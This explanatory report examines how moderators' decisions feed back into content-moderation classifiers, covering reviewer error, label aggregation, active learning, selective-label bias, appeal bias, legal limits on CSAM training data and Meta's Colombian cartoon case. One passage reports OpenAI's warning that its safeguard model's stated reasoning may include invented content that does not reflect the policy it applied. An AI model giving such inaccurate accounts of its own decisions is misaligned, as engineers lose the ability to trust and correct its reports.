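Bloomberg's 13 moderators weren't a random sample. People who are unhappy at work or afraid of losing their jobs to AI have more reason to talk to a reporter, and the 13 used different tools at different companies. Even in a random sample of 13, this result would be compatible with anything from about 64% to nearly 100% of all moderators feeling the same. The moderators also based their estimates of how often the software fails on impressions rather than measurements.

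Such interviews are better at showing how things go wrong than how often. They show that some reviewers ignore the tool's suggestions, so a company can't assume that reviewers using the tool will perform as they did in a trial. They also give a reason to measure how long it takes to correct a wrong suggestion compared with accepting it.

### How training moved Instagram's nudity figures

Reviewers' judgements also affect the statistics that platforms publish. Meta estimates prevalence by having people label content from a sample of views. In late 2025, its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to improved reviewer training and changed workflows.

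Using the midpoint of each range, that is a rise of about 54% from a change in how people label. If the new labels are right and Instagram's content stayed the same, the earlier reviewers had been missing about a third of the nudity in the sample. If the old labels were right, the newly trained reviewers could have produced the increase by mislabeling just one acceptable view in about 2,900. Meta describes the training as an improvement, which implies that it believes the new labels.

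When violations are this rare, a tiny change in how reviewers label content can look like a large change in what users see. Meta could check which has changed by having the newly trained reviewers relabel an old sample without telling them how old it is. Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, which will give it another reason to run this check.

### Speed, distress and mistakes

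Moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. A quota can leave them too little time to correct the software's errors. Suppose a reviewer must handle 2,000 flagged posts in eight hours. Agreeing with a flag takes her 10 seconds, while overruling it takes 40 because she has to choose a reason and write a note. She can overrule at most 293 posts, or about 15%, and still meet her quota. If more of the flags are wrong, she can't correct them all in time.

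The software's mistakes add to reviewers' workload. Michael Nkoko, who moderated for a Meta contractor, told Bloomberg that he had to handle appeals of wrongful removals on top of his usual daily quota.

In the emissions experiment, the time people took had almost no correlation with their accuracy. After Beck and colleagues accounted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, slower participants were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

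The work can harm the people who do it, whether or not it makes them less accurate. Research on police officers and social workers links exposure to other people's suffering with depression, anxiety and secondary traumatic stress, which is trauma symptoms caused by events that happened to someone else. The evidence for moderators is thinner. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one patient with post-traumatic stress disorder, which shows that the harm can occur but not how common it is. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a direct effect on moderators' distress and cites a survey of 188 of them. Such surveys can understate the harm if the people who suffered most have already left.

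Distress probably causes errors too. A reviewer who mutes a video to protect herself may miss the commentary that makes it a news report. Experienced reviewers also leave. Kevin, a reviewer, told Bloomberg that he and his colleagues were depressed and that he was in his last year on the job.

Companies can reduce moderators' exposure to upsetting content by letting software remove the most obvious cases. TikTok says its moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos as its technology took on more of them. Software can also show the remaining upsetting images in black and white, which researchers say is better for moderators' mental health, according to Bloomberg. A trial should measure accuracy as well as mood, because colour sometimes matters. For example, Google's reviewers looked for a rash or redness in Mark's photographs of his son, which would be hard to see in black and white.

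## How do reviewers' decisions become training data?

A reviewer who restores a wrongly removed post corrects one mistake, but the classifier will repeat it on the next similar post unless the company uses her decision to change the software. The best-known way to do this is retraining, in which engineers add the post and her decision to a set of labelled examples and fit the classifier to the set again.

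In an invented example, a television station uploads a report about a town that an armed group has captured, and the report includes 40 seconds of the group's own film. The classifier gives the report a score of 0.93 for terrorist propaganda. A reviewer confirms the flag, the platform removes the report, and the station appeals. A second reviewer notices that a newsreader is explaining the footage, and she restores the report.

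### Recording the decision

The record of a reviewer's decision should include the rule she applied, the version of the rule in force that day and her reason, because the word "acceptable" alone won't help engineers much. Engineers will later need to know the classifier's score and whether the post reached her through a flag, an appeal or a random sample.

The reason a reviewer records for a decision shows what kind of mistake the classifier made. If reviewers restore 300 posts in a month and give "news reporting" as the reason for 200 of them, engineers know the classifier needs more examples of news reporting. Engineers also need to know which version of the rule the reviewer applied, because labels go out of date when rules change. After Meta relaxed its ban on the word "shaheed", many posts that reviewers had correctly removed became misleading examples. If engineers can't tell which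 labels came from the old rule, they will train the new classifier partly on that rule.

### When reviewers disagree

The station's report now has one label of "violation" and one of "acceptable". A third reviewer could break the tie, but a simple majority vote would give a novice's answer as much weight as a specialist's. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system Facebook built to account for each reviewer's reliability.

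The basic calculation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose that half of all flagged posts like this one are propaganda. The first reviewer says "violation" for 95% of real violations but also for 20% of acceptable posts. The second says "acceptable" for 90% of acceptable posts and for 10% of violations. The odds that the report is propaganda are then

(0.5 / 0.5) × (0.95 / 0.20) × (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.53

which is a probability of about 35%. If the company wants to be 90% sure before it uses a label, it needs another opinion. A third reviewer who is as accurate as the second also says "acceptable", and the probability of propaganda falls to 5.5%. Engineers can train on that probability instead of a flat "acceptable", so that the classifier learns less from doubtful labels. Another approach, which *Can we get smarter than majority vote?* tests on mildly abusive tweets, is to train a model to predict each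 rater's answer separately.

This calculation requires an estimate of each reviewer's reliability, but the correct labels are unknown. The software can estimate the two together. In a simple version, it first treats the majority's answer on each post as correct and measures every reviewer against it. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the reliable reviewers, and measures the reviewers again. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. CLARA builds on this idea by using the classifier's score alongside the reviewers' answers, and it produces a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate.

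Facebook used the system to request extra reviews only for posts whose labels were still uncertain. This saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting, according to *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020). The figure doesn't show how much the classifiers improved.

The calculation above assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If most reviewers wrongly think that any footage from an armed group is propaganda, the software will rate the specialist who disagrees as unreliable. Expert-labelled test posts can help prevent this, because they give the software something other than the majority to measure reviewers against.

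A reviewer may also be excellent on easy posts and poor on hard ones. Meta later deployed Theodon, a system that models how each reviewer's accuracy varies with the classifier's score. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Theodon predicted the correct labels 1–4% better than the best existing methods in tests on public datasets.

OpenAI used a simpler method to find wrong labels when it built a text classifier for its language models' traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged every example where the model contradicted the label. They then audited some of the flagged examples, and if more than 30% had wrong labels, people relabelled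 all the flagged examples. This should catch isolated mistakes, but it would probably miss a hundred news reports that reviewers had all mislabelled as propaganda, because both halves would contain the same mistake.

### From label to new classifier

The station's report may have hundreds of copies, and each copy that reviewers restore adds another label. Unless engineers remove the duplicates, the classifier will learn far more from one popular video than from the rest. Duplicates also make tests unreliable, because if one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier can pass by memorizing the video.

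A similar problem can arise without exact copies. OpenAI's classifier sometimes treated the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful on its own, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. A video classifier could similarly learn to treat an armed group's logo as a sign of propaganda. News reports whose labels reviewers have corrected are valuable training examples because they show the logo in acceptable videos.

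Engineers then decide how much each example should count. Suppose the platform labels every post that scores above 0.9, and one in 1,000 of the others. Counting each labeled post from the second group 1,000 times restores the proportions of live traffic, which engineers need for measuring precision. For training, they usually want a higher proportion of violations than live traffic contains, and they don't want the largest groups to swamp the smallest. OpenAI weighted groups of samples by the square root of their size, so a group of 10,000 would count 10 times as much as a group of 100, instead of 100 times.

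The station's report can't be weighted properly because it came from an appeal, and nobody knows how likely a given user is to appeal. Labels that exist only because an earlier decision selected the post are called selective labels, and they can bias what the classifier learns.

During retraining, the software adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, so that the scores fit the labels better. One news report with a corrected label among 50,000 examples will hardly change the parameters. A few hundred might enable the classifier to distinguish a news report from the film it quotes, but they will also shift its scores for posts unrelated to news.

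Engineers test the new classifier on labels they set aside before training. They need a random sample of posts to measure overall performance, a separate set of news reports to see whether the correction worked, and a set of real propaganda to check that the classifier hasn't started to miss it.

Next, the new classifier scores live posts while the old one keeps making the decisions. Say the two agree on all but 3,000 of a day's million posts. The new classifier flags 1,000 posts that the old one would leave up, and clears 2,000 that the old one would flag. Reviewers look at a random sample from each group and find that 40% of the new flags are violations, but only 5% of the cleared posts are. The new classifier catches 400 violations that the old one missed, and misses 100 that the old one caught. It also flags 600 innocent posts that the old one left up, but clears 1,900 that the old one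 flagged, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds. Reviewers don't have to look at the other 997,000 posts for this comparison.

Before its newer AI systems make real decisions, Meta compares them with its most experienced reviewers, which is a better standard than average ones.

The old thresholds probably won't suit the new classifier, because a score of 0.9 may now mean something different. Suppose the platform used to remove posts that scored above 0.90. Using the weighted test labels, engineers find that it should now remove posts above 0.86 and send those between 0.60 and 0.86 to reviewers. The station's report now scores 0.71, so the platform would send it to a reviewer instead of removing it automatically.

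Finally, the company deploys the new classifier, ideally on a small share of traffic first and with the old version ready in case something goes wrong. It can also rescore videos it removed in recent months to find other stations' reports to restore. The whole process could take weeks.

### Four ways to act on a correction

Retraining is too slow for the station, which wants its report restored today. The company can also change a hash bank, move a threshold or, if a language model makes the decisions, rewrite the instructions and examples the model receives. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a company that already has the necessary software.

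| Change | Speed | Posts affected | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash bank | Minutes | Copies and near copies of one item | A wrong entry repeats the mistake on every copy |
| Threshold | Minutes, plus testing | Every post that scores between the old and new thresholds | Innocent posts and violations move together |
| Retraining | Days to months | New posts that resemble the corrected ones | Scores change for unrelated posts too |
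| Instructions or examples for a language model | Hours to days | Every later post the model judges under that rule | New wording changes decisions nobody had considered |

If the report's hash is in a bank of violating videos, the company should delete the hash immediately. It can also add the report to a bank of acceptable videos. Either change protects people who share that report, but not people who share a later report about another town.

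Raising the removal threshold from 0.90 to 0.94 would also keep the station's report up. But if 1,000 posts a day score between those values and 850 of them are propaganda, the company would leave up 850 violations to avoid removing 150 innocent posts, unless it sent all 1,000 to reviewers. Changing the threshold is therefore a poor way to correct a particular kind of mistake. It makes sense when a company has misjudged how much harm errors do, or when it set a low threshold for an emergency that has ended.

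### Rewriting the rule instead of retraining

An ordinary classifier never receives the written rule and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rule means labelling new examples and retraining. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that use the written rule directly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer gives the model a policy together with the content, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning.

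Suppose the policy requires the model to remove videos that contain footage made by a listed armed group. The station's report breaks that rule as written. An engineer can add an exception for news reports that use such footage to inform viewers, and the model will apply it to the next video it classifies. She should first run the old and new wording on the same 1,000 labelled posts and read every post on which the decision changes, because some of the changes will probably surprise her.

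OpenAI uses an internal model, Safety Reasoner, and says it can update the model's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. Human labels are still necessary, because OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements, and an engineer who edits a policy needs labelled posts to check whether the edit worked.

In an internal test described in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of items entirely right, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. An item counts as correct only if the model is right under several policies at once, so a model can score below 50% even if it gets most individual decisions right. For example, if there were ten policies and the model made independent mistakes, being right about each one 93% of the time would give a score of roughly 46–48%. The result suggests that a company with many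 rules should test them together.

OpenAI admits that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its reasoning models. The reasoning models are also slow and expensive to run, and in some recent launches they took up to 16% of all the computing power. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to choose which content they examine. If the small classifier misses a post, rewriting the policy won't help, because the reasoning model never receives the post.

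The model's reasoning can help an engineer guess which sentence of the policy caused an error. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so the engineer has to check the guess by changing that sentence and rerunning the test.

A company can also correct a language model by changing its examples. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of material for items relevant to a new case and gives them to the model along with the case. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes using a similar method to start enforcing against new kinds of violation within days. In such a system, the station's report could become a stored example of acceptable news. The example would help only when the software retrieved it for a similar report, and it could mislead the model if the software retrieved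 it for a video that merely looks similar.

### Choosing which posts to label

Corrections from appeals arrive whether or not they are useful for training. With active learning, engineers instead choose the posts whose labels should teach the classifier most. The simplest selection rule is to label the post *x* with the smallest value of

|*s*(*x*) − 0.5|

where *s*(*x*) is the classifier's score. Suppose there are five posts, with scores of 0.02, 0.31, 0.48, 0.55 and 0.93, and enough money to label two. The rule picks the posts at 0.48 and 0.55.

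Information theory explains why. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the expected information from a label, in bits, is

*H*(*s*) = −*s* log₂ *s* − (1 − *s*) log₂(1 − *s*)

The entropy of the classifier's prediction is almost exactly 1 bit for the post scored 0.48, but only 0.37 bits for the one scored 0.93 and 0.14 bits for the one scored 0.02. The last two predictions already strongly favor one answer, so a reviewer's label will usually add little information.

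The post at 0.93 could be the station's report, though, and its label would be very informative because the classifier is confidently wrong. Selecting only uncertain posts would leave that error uncorrected. OpenAI therefore labelled some posts chosen at random, some that scored above a threshold and some with scores closest to 0.5. Selecting posts above a threshold could find the report, and random selection could find violations that the classifier had confidently cleared.

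Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with purely random selection. Both versions began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 samples of OpenAI's traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, against 3.4% of those chosen at random. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or about 13 threats in a batch of 2,000 instead of fewer than one.

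The classifier also improved more in every category with active learning than with random selection. The size of the gain is uncertain for the rarest categories. The test set contained about 5,500 samples, and if OpenAI had drawn them at random, only one or two would have been hateful threats.

In August 2025, Google described a method that begins with a language model labelling a large pool of examples. Software groups similar examples, looks for overlaps between groups with opposite labels, and sends those confusing cases to experts. Engineers retrain the model on the experts' answers and repeat the process (joejoe1313, 2025, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*). They track the model's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa.

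Google's experiments reduced the number of training examples from 100,000 to under 500 and improved agreement with experts by up to 65%, according to PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, a summary written by a language model. That is a reduction of at least 200 times, far short of the 10,000 in the headline. It still suggests that a few hundred careful judgements can be worth more than a huge number of hasty ones. But the model started with a lot of general knowledge and its task was to judge advertisements, so 500 labels are unlikely to be enough to train a small video classifier to recognise propaganda.

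### How much does retraining help?

Companies have published very little about how much retraining on reviewers' corrections improves the systems they deploy. OpenAI's 2022 experiments come fairly close to measuring this. Its engineers trained one classifier on public and synthetic examples, and another on the same examples plus 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic. The table shows each classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1.

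| Category | Without labelled traffic | With labelled traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.086 | 0.621 |

These are large gains, so labels from a company's own traffic are worth having. But not all of the 60,000 samples were corrections of the classifier's mistakes, and a company that already has a million labels would probably gain much less from another 60,000.

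Meta's newer results are even harder to interpret. In early tests, a new kind of AI system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The improvement could come from a better model, clearer instructions or better labels.

A company could measure the effect of training on corrections by taking two copies of a classifier and training one on reviewers' corrections and the other on the same number of new labels from random posts. Engineers would then compare the two on a fresh random sample of live traffic. The test would cost little beyond the labelling, and it would show whether corrections are especially good training data, as they are reputed to be.

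### Training on material that is illegal to hold

Nearly every step so far works only if the company can keep the post, show it to more people and reuse it. With CSAM, keeping a copy may be a crime, and every extra reviewer has to look at a picture of a child's abuse.

NCMEC does much of the labelling in the US. Its analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, bringing the total to 77.1 million by the end of the year. The labels record the type of content, the estimated age range of the children and details that help police decide what is urgent, such as whether the file shows violence.

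Removing duplicates matters even more here. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique. Pictures of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Hash matching spares staff from seeing most of these copies again.

NCMEC requires at least three reviews before it shares a hash, which should remove most mistakes. If three analysts each wrongly confirmed 2% of innocent files, independently of one another, all three would confirm eight innocent files in a million. The real figure would be higher if analysts tended to misjudge the same files. NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025, so the extra reviews are worth the effort.

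Shared hashes don't help companies train a classifier for new images, because a hash leaves out nearly all the visual detail a classifier would need. Training one requires lawful access to the images themselves.

A large platform can use files it finds on its own service, as Google did with illegal images from its users' accounts. The police also hold large collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, which contains millions of unique files from investigations. A smaller company or a university can't simply ask for a copy. It might be able to send its software to an organisation that may lawfully hold the images and get back only the trained classifier or its error rates, but whether this is legal depends on the country.

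Deleting the images also makes corrections harder. The EU's interim rules limit how long they can be kept to 12 months, so if the definition of a violation changes after that, nobody can relabel the old images or use them to test the next classifier.

Innocent pictures like the ones Mark took for the doctor could help teach a classifier about medical images, but few parents would want a company to keep such pictures of their child for that purpose. Google rejected Mark's appeals, so if it used his photographs for training, it probably gave them the wrong label.

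OpenAI filled gaps in its text data with synthetic examples, but a company can't do the same for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Making AI-generated child sexual abuse images is already a crime in the UK, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a government factsheet on the new law.

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and includes a "technology testing defence". According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the law had blocked companies from testing whether their AI models could produce CSAM, or had exposed them to serious legal risk if they tried. The new power allows ministers to authorise testers, who would have a defence against prosecution. It also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation or withdraw it.

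The memorandum defines testing as investigating whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to do so. That suits a developer checking an image generator's safeguards. It doesn't appear to cover a company that wants to train a detection classifier on real abuse images or measure how many the classifier misses, so that company would need another legal basis.

The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images. People who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence, as do the intelligence agencies and Ofcom. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks this offence as not yet in force. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only certain parts of the Act took effect on 29 June. Before anyone can use the testing defence, Parliament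 must approve detailed regulations and a minister must authorise the tester.

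## What goes wrong when a classifier learns from the cases it selected?

Even a company that may lawfully keep every post it reviews has labels for only a small part of its traffic. Reviewers mostly see posts that the classifier flagged, so each version of the classifier largely determines what the next one learns from. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if the judge releases him, so nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have returned.

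Verification bias is an older medical term for a closely related problem. If doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, such as those who look ill, they can misjudge how accurate their first test is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on the subject.

In moderation, unlike in bail decisions, a reviewer can judge a post whether or not the platform removed it, so the platform can get the missing labels, though they are expensive.

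### A recall of 95% that is really 76%

Suppose 10,000 of a day's posts are terrorist propaganda. Of these, 8,000 resemble propaganda that reviewers have labelled before, and the classifier flags 7,600 of them. The other 2,000 take a new form, and the classifier flags none of them.

| | Violating posts | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known forms | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 | 95% |
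| New form | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 7,600 | 2,400 | 76% |

Engineers who test the classifier on labelled posts see only the first row, because their test set has no examples of the new form. They report a recall of 95% and find no evidence against it in their data.

Retraining leaves the gap in place. Reviewers confirm the 7,600 flagged posts and engineers add them to the training set, but these include none of the 2,000 posts in the new form. If the next version catches 97% of posts in the known forms, its real recall is 78%. If the new form meanwhile doubles to 4,000 posts, real recall falls to 65% while reported recall rises to 97%.

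*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same two effects in software that recommends products or videos, where users can respond only to what the software shows them. Adding their responses to the training data makes the data less representative, and adding them to the test set makes the bias harder to see. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) similarly describes the core problem as evaluation data that come from the decision system people want to improve.

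Harmless posts can stay misclassified in the same way. Suppose a platform automatically removes everything that scores above 0.95 and records each removal as a violation. A harmless kind of post that scores 0.97 then becomes a training example of propaganda, and the next version of the classifier will probably score it even higher. At Meta, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, a borderline post that the classifier removes may still go to a reviewer, depending partly on how many views it has and whether its score is below a manually set threshold. Reviewers can therefore label removals the classifier was unsure about, but not the mistakes it made with high confidence.

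*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* measured the gap on a live platform, Bluesky. Its annotators agreed that about 84% of the posts Bluesky had labelled as harmful did break the rules, so an audit of those posts alone would look fairly good. But they also found 27 violations among 1,000 random posts, and Bluesky's system had missed most of them. The paper puts the system's recall on that sample at 12%, a rough figure because it is based on so few violations. The paper also states that Bluesky flagged 0.6% of the random posts, all correctly, which would make the recall about 22%.

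Many of the violations Bluesky missed resembled posts it had flagged. The annotators judged 35% of the 1,000 unflagged posts most similar to flagged ones to be violations. Bluesky's labels mostly cover things like sexual content and rudeness, so these numbers are little evidence of how much terrorist propaganda a platform misses.

### Why random samples are expensive

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the posts that nobody flagged, and to weight each label by one over the post's chance of selection. Let π*ᵢ* be the chance of selecting post *i*, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the post is a violation and 0 if it isn't. Then

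estimated number of misses = Σ *yᵢ* / π*ᵢ*

where the sum runs over the reviewed posts. A violation enters the sum with probability π*ᵢ* and then counts 1/π*ᵢ* times, so on average it counts once.

Weighting works only if every post has some chance of being selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that selective labels rarely meet this condition, because some cases are so easy for people to dismiss that they never get a label. A platform that reviews only posts above a threshold gives the posts below it no chance of selection, and no weighting can make up for their absence.

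Violations are rare, so a sample of unflagged posts contains few of them. Suppose the 10,000 violating posts are among 100 million, the base rate from the earlier examples. Sampling 1 in 1,000 unflagged posts means about 100,000 reviews, or nearly 1,700 hours at a minute each. With 2,400 missed violations, reviewers should expect to find two or three. Each one they find represents 1,000 misses, so the estimated recall is 79% if they find two and 72% if they find three. There is also a 9% chance that they find none, which would make the classifier appear to have caught every violation. To estimate the number of misses to within about 10%, they would have to find roughly 380, which means reviewing 16 million posts.

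Stratified sampling reduces the work this takes. Engineers group posts by classifier score and sample more heavily from the groups where violations are more likely. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends this method because plain random sampling could burden companies disproportionately, and its simulations show that stratified sampling can estimate recall efficiently.

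The low-scoring group still matters because it is so large. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), a study of Reddit, sorted comments into four groups by how many classifiers flagged them. People judged 1% of the comments in the lowest group to be violations, and 9.5%, 12% and 28% in the others. If, for example, the lowest group contained 950,000 of a million comments, and a fifth of the remaining 50,000 were violations, the lowest group would contain 9,500 of the 19,500 violations, or nearly half.

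Pinterest draws a sample of this kind every day to estimate what share of views goes to violating content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even a post with a score near zero some chance of being selected. Because the software later divides by the chance of selection, a bad risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In three policy areas, using the score increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation, moderate use of the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Relying on the score much more heavily made the margin almost three times as wide as moderate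 use did.

Pinterest's simulation favors the method because most of its simulated violations get high scores. Posts containing a new form of propaganda may get low ones. Suppose that in the example the 400 missed posts of known forms are among a million posts scoring just below the threshold, and the 2,000 posts of the new form are scattered among the other 99 million. If the platform divides its 100,000 reviews equally between the two groups, it should find about 20 of the 400 but only one of the 2,000. The chance that reviewers see no example of the new form would be 36%, compared with 14% for a plain random sample. I'd therefore keep a good part of the budget for plain random sampling, even though it looks wasteful.

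Randomly sampling private uploads to find missed CSAM is expensive, and it also invades people's privacy. Reviewers would look through innocent pictures from about 100,000 people to find perhaps two or three missed images. A company could reasonably limit random audits to public posts and accept that it knows less about its recall on private uploads.

### Exploration, reports and tips

Platforms can also explore by sending unfamiliar kinds of posts to reviewers, as Meta does with its bonus for rarely reviewed scores. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) models moderation as a repeated choice between automatic removal and human review, in which the software requests reviews of uncertain posts partly to learn from reviewers' decisions. This should help reduce wrongful removals, but it does less for violations the software confidently rates as harmless, because those posts don't count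 as uncertain.

A platform can check its automatic removals for mistakes by sending a random 1% of them to reviewers. The posts stay down during the review, so viewers face no extra risk. A court that wanted to check its bail denials for mistakes would have to release defendants it considered dangerous.

Past flags are an uncertain guide to where to look for abuse. *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026) compared two lists of 25 accounts, one chosen by number of flagged replies and the other by proportion of replies flagged. The first list covered 76% of all flagged replies in the historical data, but the second had a flagging rate about 1.85 times as high in held-out test data. The first list had left out smaller accounts with a higher proportion of flagged replies. Both lists depend on flags, so neither would reveal abuse that nobody had flagged.

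User reports don't depend on the classifier, so they can bring in kinds of content it has never learned to recognise. But whether a post gets reported depends on who sees it. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report content they were looking for, and that Pinterest's prevalence estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed reports. A propaganda film that circulates among sympathisers may get no reports. Police, researchers or another platform may find it instead, and a few examples from them could be enough for engineers to search for similar posts.

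Nobody knows the chance that a given post will attract a report or a tip, so engineers can't weight these labels properly. Reports can still disprove a claim about recall. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, point out that each confirmed report of a post the system left up is a miss. With *T* correct removals and *C* confirmed reports,

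recall ≤ *T* / (*T* + *C*)

In the worked example *T* is 7,600, so more than 400 confirmed reports would rule out a recall of 95%, even if most people who saw the posts never reported them. The company must include in *T* every violating post it removed in that policy area, by whatever route, or the ceiling on recall will be too low. It must also leave out of the count of confirmed reports any that succeeded only because the rule changed or new evidence emerged.

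### Who appeals?

Successful appeals provide training data on mistakes that somebody has already found, but they overrepresent groups that appeal more often. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts, half from news organisations and half from private users. If news organisations appeal 60% of their removals, private users appeal 4% of theirs, and all these appeals succeed, the platform restores 300 news posts and 20 private ones.

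Engineers now have 320 corrected labels, 94% of them for news organisations' posts. If they treat the other 9,680 removals as confirmed violations, 680 of those labels will be wrong. The next classifier will learn to leave up news organisations' posts and keep removing private users' posts. Appeals will fall because the users most likely to appeal will have fewer posts removed, and the company may think it has fixed most of the problem.

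So engineers should record a removal as unknown if nobody has appealed or checked it. They can measure the errors that appeals miss by having people review a random sample of unappealed removals. This takes much less reviewing than looking for missed violations, because mistakes are common among removals. In the example, a sample of 500 would contain about 35 wrongful removals.

A count of successful appeals sets a minimum for the number of errors. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a platform that aims for at most 3% of its removals to be wrong. If it removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 on appeal, it has missed the target, unless more than 36% of those reversals were undeserved. The argument holds regardless of who appeals, but it depends on the company granting justified appeals.

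### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person who lay bleeding on the ground. The Spanish caption changed the police motto to "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

Sixteen months later, in January 2022, Meta removed the comment. A reviewer had mistakenly entered the cartoon into a hash bank for criminal organisations, and the software had matched the old comment to it. By then three people had viewed the comment and nobody had reported it.

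To guard against this, Meta required two reviewers to agree before it added an image to a bank under its policy on dangerous organisations. If Meta followed its procedure, both reviewers made the same mistake.

When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but gave a different reason, that the cartoon broke its rule on violence and incitement. Meta later conceded that both decisions were wrong, so the appeal had produced a second false label.

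The bank had also removed the cartoon elsewhere. Users appealed 215 of those removals and won 210 of the appeals, or 98%. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's comment, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Oversight Board brought the case to Meta's attention. Meta only then restored the comment and reversed all the remaining removals and any penalties.

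The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision omits the total number of removals because Meta barred the Board from publishing it, arguing that the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of Meta's matching systems. If the total had been 5,000, the records would have contained 210 labels of "acceptable" and 4,790 of "violation" for the same innocent cartoon. Any classifier trained on those records would have learned to treat mockery of the police as support for organised crime.

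This is an unusually clear example of appeal bias because the true error rate was 100%. Although the appeals were useless for counting the mistakes, they were an excellent way to detect that there was a problem. Nine successes in the first ten appeals would have been reason enough to suspend the entry.

The Oversight Board asked Meta for three changes:

1. Reassess banked items that attract many appeals, and many successful ones, and remove them if they don't break the rules.
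2. Limit the time between identifying a suspect entry and taking it out of the bank.
3. Publish the rate of mistaken entries for each content policy.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta partly accepted the first recommendation. Some teams were adopting an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a banked item after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review it again. Teams also move items that don't break the rules to "ignore" banks, which should prevent the same mistake from happening again. On the second recommendation, Meta preferred to set separate deadlines for each bank. Some established banks already flagged items with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

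Meta refused the third request, saying that error rates for individual banks could confuse people without context because a later step may correct an earlier error. That concern has some merit, but the Board had asked for rates by policy, not by bank. In the cartoon's case, the later steps also failed for at least a month.

A circuit breaker helps only when people appeal. Few people would appeal a removal for child abuse material if they feared drawing more attention to themselves, so an image wrongly added to a bank of such material could stay there for years. These banks need regular checks of randomly chosen entries by staff who are legally allowed to view the images.

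### Labels copied from the model's suggestion

A reviewer's label is supposed to give engineers information that the classifier's output doesn't. If she sees the classifier's suggestion first, automation bias may lead her to repeat it, and engineers will then train the next version on the previous version's output, recorded as a human label.

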